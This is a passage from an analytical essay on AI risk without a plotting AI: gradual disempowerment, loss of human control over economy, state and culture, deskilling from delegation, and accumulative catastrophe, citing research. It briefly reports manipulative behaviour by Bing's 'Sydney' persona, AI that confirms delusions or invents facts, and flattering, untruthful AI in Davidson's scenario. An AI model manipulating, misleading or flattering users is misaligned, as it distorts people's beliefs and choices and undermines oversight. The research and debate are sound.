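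A commenter on the same essay doubted that industry would be the cause of death if people had kept AI under control. The commenter argued that technology advanced enough to run an economy without humans would probably also provide much faster ways to kill everyone, so someone would use a weapon first, deliberately or by accident. This objection is strongest against the slow depletion at the end of the Production Web and weaker against Christiano's original story, in which people survive and grow richer but no longer decide what happens.

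## Loss of human influence over economy, state and culture

Christiano's story, in which people grow richer but lose their say, is mostly about companies and what they measure. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply similar reasoning to governments and culture. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without a coordinated seizure of power. The argument has six claims:

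1. Economies, states and cultures roughly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
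4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The first claim allows for a great deal of failure, and Kulveit and colleagues mention human trafficking, confiscated property and genocide. But even the worst regimes needed people to run them, which gave those people some influence, and regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. AI could remove these limits by doing the work that regimes have needed people to do.

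In Kulveit and colleagues' account, no AI system has to seek power. Humans can keep losing influence while every system does what its owner asked, so this is a pathway in the weak sense. Critics of the account mostly doubt that it would end in catastrophe without misaligned AI.

### Control by choice and control by being needed

Kulveit and colleagues call control explicit when people exert it deliberately, by voting, boycotting companies, going on strike or turning down jobs in industries they dislike. Implicit control is the influence people have because institutions need them. For example, a government that lets its workers fall ill loses output and tax revenue, so it has a reason to pay for clinics even if it never holds an election. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control matters more, and that people underrate it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

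Some explicit control also depends on people being needed. A strike works because the factory stops. If the owner can run the factory without people, the workers still have the right to strike but gain nothing by using it.

Voting depends less directly on the state needing people's work, since a ballot counts the same whoever casts it. Pensioners in rich democracies have a lot of political influence without working. But their countries still need other people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so their example doesn't show what would happen to voters in a country that no longer needed people in those roles.

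### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of output has been around 60% for over a century. These figures reflect a loop in which people earn money by working and spend it on things they want, which gives companies a reason to produce those things. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas help provide a cup of coffee because they want to be paid, and the customer buys it with money earned the same way.

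Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI might make those decisions too. Firms would have strong reasons to let it. They can copy an AI system in minutes, and software isn't subject to the minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes that come with employing people. Expectations could speed up the change. If students expect AI to do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will then need the AI.

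Without wages, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. Firms might sell mainly to other automated firms, as in the Production Web scenario. People might get little warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

### The state

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed European states to become more responsive, and other researchers link it to public schooling and wider political rights. Kulveit and colleagues add the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, which invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later. This history suggests that being needed helped people win rights, but it is weaker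 evidence that people would lose established rights once governments no longer needed them.

Taxes show how the dependence could change. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of national output that taxes on work can raise:

maximum share = L / (1 + εL)

The amount that taxes on work can raise depends on labour's share of income and on how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises (ε). If ε is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, these taxes can raise at most 37.5% of output when labour's share is 60%, but only 9% when it is 10%. At 10%, a government would have to get most of its money elsewhere, probably from AI companies and their owners.

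Armed forces and police also restrain a government. Rulers can't mistreat soldiers and police too badly, or harm their families, because they might stage a coup or stand aside during an uprising. Individual officers can also refuse orders. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs, and might let the state stop protests before they grew. Rulers would also have reason to replace officials with AI systems, which, if properly controlled, wouldn't take bribes or build rival centres of power. AI could also draft and interpret laws, and citizens might eventually need AI to understand what the law required of them.

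### What oil states show

Some states already depend little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government relies largely on outside income such as oil revenue. Such a government can keep taxes low, which gives citizens less reason to get involved in politics, and can pay influential families and the army to stay loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that relies on AI profits to become less responsive to its citizens in the same way.

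The comparison supports part of the argument, since oil wealth in Saudi Arabia and Oman has coincided with little political influence for citizens, though not with widespread destitution. Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament, yet many of its citizens live comfortably on public jobs and subsidies. Irwin and colleagues exaggerate when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, because Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries.

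Oil money does not always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has remained one. Countries that are democracies when AI revenue arrives might also remain democracies.

Another difference makes the comparison with oil states too reassuring. Even a totalitarian state that pays its security forces with oil money needs people to staff them, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, whereas a state with advanced AI might not. There is no existing example of a government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their obedience.

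Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge of, for example, 10% on billed use of AI models. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would benefit too. The tax would replace lost revenue but also make governments more dependent on AI. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

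### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and customs that spread from person to person. Useful ones, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, often spread because they help the communities that adopt them. Harmful ones spread too, but an ideology that ruins its followers eventually has no one left to spread it. AI could weaken that limit if it produced, selected and passed on ideas itself.

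In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) distinguishes three ways AI can change culture. It can make stories, songs and news more cheaply than people do, choose what reaches an audience, and become the friend, therapist or debating partner with whom someone works out what they believe. Sahoo considers the last the most profound, because people form their values largely in conversation.

An early example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Users could then get similar behaviour from another company's model, Llama 3.1, with a few lines of prompting. A pattern can therefore pass from one AI system to another through published text, although in this case people did most of the spreading because they found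 Sydney fascinating. Kulveit and colleagues say the harm was small.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025), a set of notes he calls very rough, Tom Davidson doubts that culture would turn against people who still had money. He argues that AI may supply most culture, but people would still choose what to consume. In his view, those who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy people who were doing well.

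Sahoo's account suggests the reply that culture also shapes what people choose. People whose tastes have changed simply want different things, so they may not notice the change the way they would notice losing a job. Neither side has measured how strong these effects would be. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence over culture, which would at least give them something to measure.

### How one loss weakens the remedy for another

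People usually count on one institution to correct another, as when governments regulate companies or voters replace governments. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm between institutions. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking.

A remedy can also shift the problem from the economy to the state. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government gives everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. This solves the immediate problem, but citizens now depend on a government they used to fund. If it later cuts the payments, they can't withhold taxes or labour in response. Their safety depends on how responsive the government is to them, and the loss of jobs has removed one reason for it to respond.

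Measures meant to preserve human influence over culture or the state can weaken it instead. A government could protect people from manipulative AI content by regulating what AI systems may say, but this would give officials more power over what voters hear. Making the government more directly answerable to voters would help if voters' opinions were still their own, but could do harm if AI systems had shaped those opinions.

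The links could also work in people's favour. If a society starts with a responsive government and well-informed voters, they might keep its economy in order. Kulveit and colleagues show that correction can fail, but not that it usually does. They expect it to fail because competition pushes companies, governments and individuals alike towards using more AI.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

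*Relative disempowerment* means people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks. *Absolute disempowerment* means people have less than before in real terms and may struggle to meet basic needs. The following invented figures show how relative disempowerment could become absolute.

| | Before | After growth | After growth, with costlier essentials |
|---|---|---|---|
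| Total output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that people direct | 60% | 6% | 6% |
| Output that people direct | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Output that AI systems direct | 40 | 940 | 940 |
| Cost of food, housing and energy | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Left for everything else | 40 | 40 | Nothing, with a shortfall of 20 |

People direct 60 units in each of the first two columns, and those units buy the same things in both. But people control one and a half times as much as AI systems in the first column, while AI systems control almost 16 times as much as people in the second. This matters whenever people and AI systems compete, such as in bidding for land or funding political campaigns.

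In the last column, essentials are four times as expensive because AI systems need land and energy for data centres and can outbid people for both. People's 60 units no longer cover the basics, although the economy is ten times its original size. Whether relative disempowerment becomes absolute depends on prices. If AI also made food and energy much cheaper to produce, people could live well on 6% of output.

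Kulveit and colleagues apply the distinction to each of the three systems.

| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People prosper, but most activity serves AI operations | People can't afford necessities, or markets stop supplying them |
| State | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI advice they can't check | The state treats people as a threat to manage, under laws they can't follow |
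| Culture | Human art flourishes but reaches a small part of the whole | Machines spread ideas that harm people, and few people can resist them |

Kulveit and colleagues cite Indigenous peoples in North America as an example of relative cultural loss. Digital media have helped their artists reach more people and produce more elaborate work, but their cultures are still marginal in the countries where they live.

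Relative disempowerment, if drastic and permanent, might be an existential catastrophe even if nobody became poorer. People who would be content with a good life and little influence might not consider it a catastrophe.

### The first steps so far

Labour's share of income is the most obvious early indicator, and in the United States it is falling. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. That is the lowest since the series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives comparable figures of 63.9% for early 2000 and 53.7% for the first quarter of 2026.

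Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

AI can't explain most of the decline in labour's share. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the share stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, so the decline began long before today's AI. Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far. He also saw signs that AI was replacing workers, particularly younger and less experienced ones, in some sectors.

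Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether AI has reduced employment among young workers. In the United States, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number employed. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

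The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. If a company with 100 employees loses ten each year and cuts its yearly hiring from ten people to eight, hiring falls by 20%, but the workforce shrinks by only 2% in the first year. The French results could therefore be an early stage of what the American study found. They could also reflect a weak hiring market that has little to do with AI, and the Canadian results fit that explanation better.

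None of this is close to gradual disempowerment, because income that no longer goes to workers goes to shareholders and other owners, who are also people. US corporate profits rose 9% in a single quarter while labour's share fell. So far the figures show income shifting from some people to others, not to machines. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of output separately from those of labour and capital, and tracking how many major business decisions AI makes.

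Projecting the trend in labour's share is not very informative. The share would reach zero in about 125 years at its average rate of decline since 2000, but in about 15 years at the latest quarter's rate. A single quarter is a poor basis for a projection, and the 26-year average is too if AI is about to change the trend.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of meaningful influence and a lasting lack of any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI, or delegation that people can reverse, does not qualify. Even if the labour share fell to zero, people would still have votes, property and the ability to change course.

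### Advisers and representatives

Davidson mainly objects that aligned AI would help people keep control. Like Shulman on the Production Web, he expects truthful AI advisers to warn leaders in time to make a deal. He adds that the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

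One proposal is to give ordinary people AI representatives too. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) objects that companies and governments would also have representatives, and could afford better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but a clever opponent can sometimes beat them because they are still human. A cheap AI model might have no such chance against the most powerful one that money can buy.

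A company's AI systems could also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal representatives would pursue different aims. Kulveit still thinks representatives would help somewhat, but he thinks people would also need a state committed to protecting their influence. His argument answers the proposal as it applies to ordinary citizens, but it is less convincing against Davidson's point about leaders, who would have the most powerful advisers.

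Much of the disagreement depends on whom the AI is aligned with. A government's AI could serve the institution, the president or the public, and its makers might call it aligned in each case. If it serves the institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer shape. If it serves the president, it could make a dictatorship easier.

Both sides rely on argument alone here. Kulveit's research group tried to test how AI systems of unequal strength bargain with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding.

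### Capital and transfers

Davidson also disputes the step from lost wages to lost economic power. If people own the machines, they receive the income the machines produce. Competition gives companies a reason to let AI run their operations, but no obvious reason to give it ownership. An owner can tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, competition among easily copied systems might push those wages close to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the wages.

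In the earlier example, where people direct 60 units out of 1,000, a 50% tax on the other 940 would raise 470. If the government passed all of it on to people, they would direct 530 units, or 53% of output, so on paper ordinary taxation could reverse nearly the whole loss.

One argument against relying on ownership or taxation to preserve human influence is that both depend on the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't recover from confiscation that way. Choosing the right investments would also be hard in a rapidly changing economy. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution rich and powerful but lost ground to entrepreneurs.

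This reply has some historical support, since governments have confiscated property and old elites have declined. But the aristocracy lost its wealth to other people, so its decline shows that wealth can change hands quickly but doesn't show whether it would pass to AI systems. Davidson has the stronger case on that point, though he accepts that wealth could become extremely concentrated because many people already own little capital.

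### Voters, strikers and machine-breakers

People might also notice what was happening and stop it. Davidson thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from AI and better information than anyone has today. There are already signs of a political response. According to Reuters, the outcome of the November 2026 US midterm elections depended partly on a backlash against the rapid expansion of AI.

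Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, develops this objection into a broader critique of gradual accounts, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička argues that these accounts describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes and new laws, and that they treat people as onlookers. History suggests that people resist. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and striking American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023.

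Jedlička also expects countries to respond differently because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions. That makes a worldwide loss of influence less likely. Kulveit and colleagues answer that countries that limit AI would fall behind, so the most powerful economies would be those where people had the least influence. They don't estimate how large this disadvantage would be.

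Several things could delay a response to the loss of human influence. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a company whose board overrules its AI and whose share price then falls because the AI's strategy was better. The success of early adopters encourages others to follow. Economic growth could also hide the loss, and an automated police force could make protest less effective. Climate change shows that clear warnings don't always lead to adequate action, though it harms the leaders who ignore it much less than losing power would.

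History supports Jedlička's point that people often resist disruptive technology, so a smooth, unopposed loss of human influence is unlikely. But it doesn't support the idea that resistance changes the outcome, since the machine-breakers didn't stop mechanisation, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. Two claims about the future rest on argument rather than historical evidence: that AI could suppress resistance more effectively, and that today's resistance will grow strong enough to change the outcome.

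### How everyone, including leaders, would lose control

Jedlička allows that some paths might lead to a final loss of control. Davidson can see how most people might lose influence, but not how the presidents and chief executives at the top would lose theirs if their AI systems were truthful and obedient. He guesses that a world in which every human loses power even though alignment has been solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

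*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a chain of causes. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge its decisions, and the delegation becomes irreversible. Research on individual reliance on AI is relevant to the loss of skills, but the rest of the chain is untested. The paper also doesn't explain why leaders with truthful advisers would let the delegation become irreversible.

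Davidson himself offers a more complete version, in which about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and people come to prefer AI that flatters them. Many adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the idea that AI deserves to pursue its own projects or that the distant future doesn't matter. Truthful AI remains available, but most people dismiss its warnings as attacks on their way of life. Those who do listen use AI less and fall behind. Davidson found this version more convincing than he expected. However, its AI systems are untruthful and pursue worthless projects of their own, so at least some of them fall outside the weak sense.

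Rulers have lost power before while keeping their titles. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't decide what it collects or how the government spends the money. A future president might likewise keep only formal authority over automated ministries. Parliament's supporters executed one king and drove out another as the monarchy lost its power, so the British case fits Jedlička's expectation of conflict better than it fits a gradual slide.

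Even if Davidson's scepticism is justified, there is a serious structural risk that almost everyone could lose influence through markets and automation, while the few who own or control AI keep theirs without ever planning to seize power. Every AI system involved could be doing exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues would consider this only partway to the final outcome they describe, because some people would still be in charge. But if the arrangement became permanent, it could resemble the lasting totalitarian regime that Greaves gives as an example of an existential catastrophe.

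## Delegated decisions, lost skills and weaker recovery

People can keep their jobs and still lose control of the decisions they are supposed to make. In a hypothetical benefits office, 50 caseworkers decide 1,000 applications a week. The office buys an AI system that drafts the decisions, and the same staff can now approve 5,000 a week. At first they know the rules well and catch most of the system's mistakes. Over the years the experienced staff retire, and their replacements, who have never decided a case alone, approve drafts that their predecessors would have questioned. If a serious fault then forces the office to switch the system off, even a fully skilled staff would fall behind by 4,000 applications a week, and the less skilled replacements would probably fall behind by more.

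Every step in this example was reasonable when the office took it. People hand over a task, practise it less, become worse at judging the result, and end up needing the system. This differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because institutions stop needing their work. The office still employs its caseworkers, and a person still signs every decision.

Signing off on a decision doesn't guarantee control over it. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. In one example, each caseworker used to have two hours per application in a 40-hour week and now has 24 minutes. An organisation can also keep legal authority over a system, and physical access to it, but be unable to stop using it because there is no workable alternative.

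Ordinary caution may not prevent this. The philosopher Vredenburgh discusses the precautionary principle, which is roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies likely enough to cause very serious harm. What the rule excludes depends on whether they assess each step separately or all the steps together. Suppose a government rejects any project with more than a 1% chance of leaving a public service unable to run without AI. A hundred projects with a 0.5% chance each would all pass, but if the chances are independent, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the projects has that result.

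### What people hand over in conversation

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

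One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might wrongly convince them that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their real position.

Losing a skill counts as disempowerment under this definition only if the person needs the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. Someone who navigates by GPS and has forgotten how to steer by the stars isn't disempowered. The caseworkers' lost skill counts because without it they can't tell whether a decision is right.

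Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each type of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user returning to express regret.

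| Type | What "severe" means | Share of conversations rated severe | Share with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

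The most common severe type therefore occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this type. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with about 5% each for healthcare and wellness and for society and culture. The share was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

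Distorted actions most closely resemble the delegation in the benefits office. Some users asked what to write to a romantic partner, sent the AI's words unchanged and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me". Other users asked the AI whether to shower or eat first.

Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People talked more about high-risk topics, but the rates also rose within those topics. New models came out at about the same time, but the rise was too gradual for their release to fully explain it. The users who leave ratings may also have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about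 those mistakes become rarer and personal conversations make up more of the sample.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of thumbs up than average. They also rated conversations highly when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. They gave lower ratings than average when they had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted.

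These ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train AI. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a program that scores responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each and used the model's scores to choose among them. The chosen responses were disempowering about as often as responses picked at random, so training on such scores might not make the problem much worse, but it wouldn't correct it either.

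The sample covers a single company's product. Sharma and colleagues also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not see whether anyone grew more dependent over several months. The results are weak evidence about hospitals or ministries, where a mistaken decision affects many people and colleagues may check it.

### What happens when the help is gone

Several experiments have tested whether people who practise less do worse on their own. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and a control group solved them alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these, and the control group solved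 74%.

That gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but kept those in the AI group who had got their answers from the AI. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before giving anyone access to the AI. The table gives the results for the last three problems, which everyone did without AI.

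| Group in the second experiment | Problems solved | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, without AI | 77% | 7% |
| Everyone with access to AI | 71% | 10% |
| Those who mainly asked it for answers (61% of the AI group) | 65% | 13% |
| Those who asked for hints or clarification (27%) | 76% | 5% |
| Those who said they didn't use it (12%) | 89% | 7% |

Access to AI was random, so the six-point gap between the first two rows is good evidence that access caused the loss. The difference in skipping between those rows could be due to chance. The last three rows are harder to interpret because participants chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it did much the same work as the control group, but their solve rate was 12 percentage points higher, so the people in these rows probably differed in other ways too, such as how hard they were willing to try.

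*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked a simulated AI for help more often when asking had less of a downside, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes that the loss of skill depends on how people use AI. Assistants that hold back the answer may preserve learning, but people who use them have not yet done better on their own than people who practised without AI.

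Most of these participants were learning or refreshing a skill, and Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about 15 minutes. The argument about delegation also depends on experienced people losing skills they already have. The best-known evidence for that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous.

In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their four clinics introduced AI detection for some examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. The fall was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

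The study was not randomised, and each period lasted only three months, so the season or a different mix of patients might explain some of the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further criticisms. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become less skilled.

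A Norwegian trial tested more directly what happens when doctors have to go back to working without AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
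|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline may have been temporary, since they were still using AI in other examinations during the same months. If so, doctors regain the lost performance when they stop using AI, which is reassuring for anyone who might have to take a task back.

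The Norwegian trial is too small to settle the question. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also didn't help those doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after clinics introduced AI. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result "reassuring", though doctors may also have improved through three years of practice.

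### Weakened systems and a final shock

A society could lose much more than skills in this way. In what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller, local harms that spread through connected institutions and make one another worse, until society can't absorb a shock it would once have survived. Kasirzadeh distinguishes this from a decisive catastrophe, in which a single superintelligent system can reach almost every part of the economy and grows stronger as it gains resources.

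An example with banks shows how a threshold can stay hidden. Vredenburgh points out that banks held less and less cash during decades of deregulation, but a bank in trouble could still borrow from others. Suppose five banks each hold 12 units of cash and will lend one another whatever they have. Each bank's cash falls by one unit a year. The last column gives the result if customers of one bank suddenly withdraw 30 units that year.

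| Year | Cash per bank | Cash in all five banks | Result of a withdrawal of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 60 | The banks pay, with 30 left |
| 3 | 9 | 45 | The banks pay, with 15 left |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | The banks pay, with nothing left |
| 7 | 5 | 25 | The banks can't pay |

The shock is the same size in every row. Customers who get their money in year 6 notice no difference from year 0, and politicians have no failure to respond to. Vredenburgh therefore doubts that accidents will prompt timely regulation of this sort of risk, although they have done so for nuclear power. A better remedy is a stress test, in which a regulator works out what a sudden shock would do to the banks. In this example, a stress test in year 3 would show that half the original margin had gone.

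Kasirzadeh's own example is a scenario set in 2040 called "the perfect storm MISTER", where MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, fake videos and messages have made it hard to know what to believe, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Criminals can get into networks through household devices, and people censor themselves because they expect to be watched.

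An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This scenario illustrates the accumulative idea poorly because its final shock is enormous. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better scenario would keep the shock small and explain why a weakened society couldn't cope with it, as the banking example does.

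### When a loss becomes permanent

Even a collapse isn't necessarily an existential catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to restore their lost influence. The benefits office doesn't meet that condition if it could hire and train enough caseworkers within a few years. A long disruption doesn't prove permanence either, because a society that hasn't yet recovered might still do so later.

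The paper splits the probability of an existential outcome into two parts, one with a civilisation-scale catastrophe and one without:

chance of permanent loss = (chance of catastrophe × chance of not recovering from it) + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe

Under this formula, lost skills could matter even if they never cause a catastrophe. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, the chance of not recovering from one is 5%, and the chance of a permanent loss without any catastrophe is 1%. The total chance of permanent loss is then 1.5%. If people's dependence on AI raises the chance of not recovering to 20%, the total doubles to 3%, even though catastrophes are no more likely. These figures are invented, and the paper gives no estimates of its own.

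Dependence on AI would weaken recovery if the shock also disabled the AI. Engineers who had never run a power grid by hand would then have to learn during a blackout. Organisations can prepare by keeping independent backup systems and some people who can do the work, and by practising switching to them. Lost skills are also easier to restore than many other losses, because manuals survive and people can retrain. Permanent loss is more plausible if people also lose the authority or organisation they would need to start retraining.

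### Do harms build up faster than societies adapt?

The evidence is much better for the early links in this chain than for the later ones.

| Link | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| People hand decisions to AI | Sharma and colleagues' 1.5 million conversations | Personal use of one product |
| They then do worse alone | Short experiments, and conflicting results from colonoscopy | Little on experienced workers over many years |
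| They get worse at judging the AI's work | None from these studies, which tested people's own performance | Whether they miss more of the AI's mistakes |
| Institutions can't take decisions back | Argument | Trials in which an institution switches its AI off |
| Separate harms weaken society as a whole | Argument, with finance as a comparison | A tested model of how the harms interact |
| A shock then causes permanent collapse | Argument | Any example on a global scale |

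The later links depend on how fast AI damages institutions and how fast people repair them, and nobody has measured either rate. In the banking example, total cash falls by five units a year. If a regulator makes the banks put back three units a year, they reach the danger point in year 16 instead of year 7. If they put back five, they never reach it. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes partial recoveries, but its overall trend towards fragility is an assumption. She calls for simulations to test the idea and for research into early warning signs.

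History provides many examples of repair. Aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance have all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards. Past civilisations have also collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that today's world is far more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the pandemic is also an example of recovery, and international connections helped scientists share data and develop vaccines.

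The strongest reason to doubt that people will adapt in time is that both kinds of early warning may fail. Users in Sharma and colleagues' study liked many of the conversations that put their judgement at risk, so customer complaints won't reliably alert developers. Regulators also have little reason to act while a system still absorbs every shock. The 2008 financial crisis fits this part of Kasirzadeh's account well, since central banks used stress tests much more only after banks had failed. It doesn't fit the final step, because governments rescued the banks and economies eventually recovered.

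## Which pathways remain if no AI system plans

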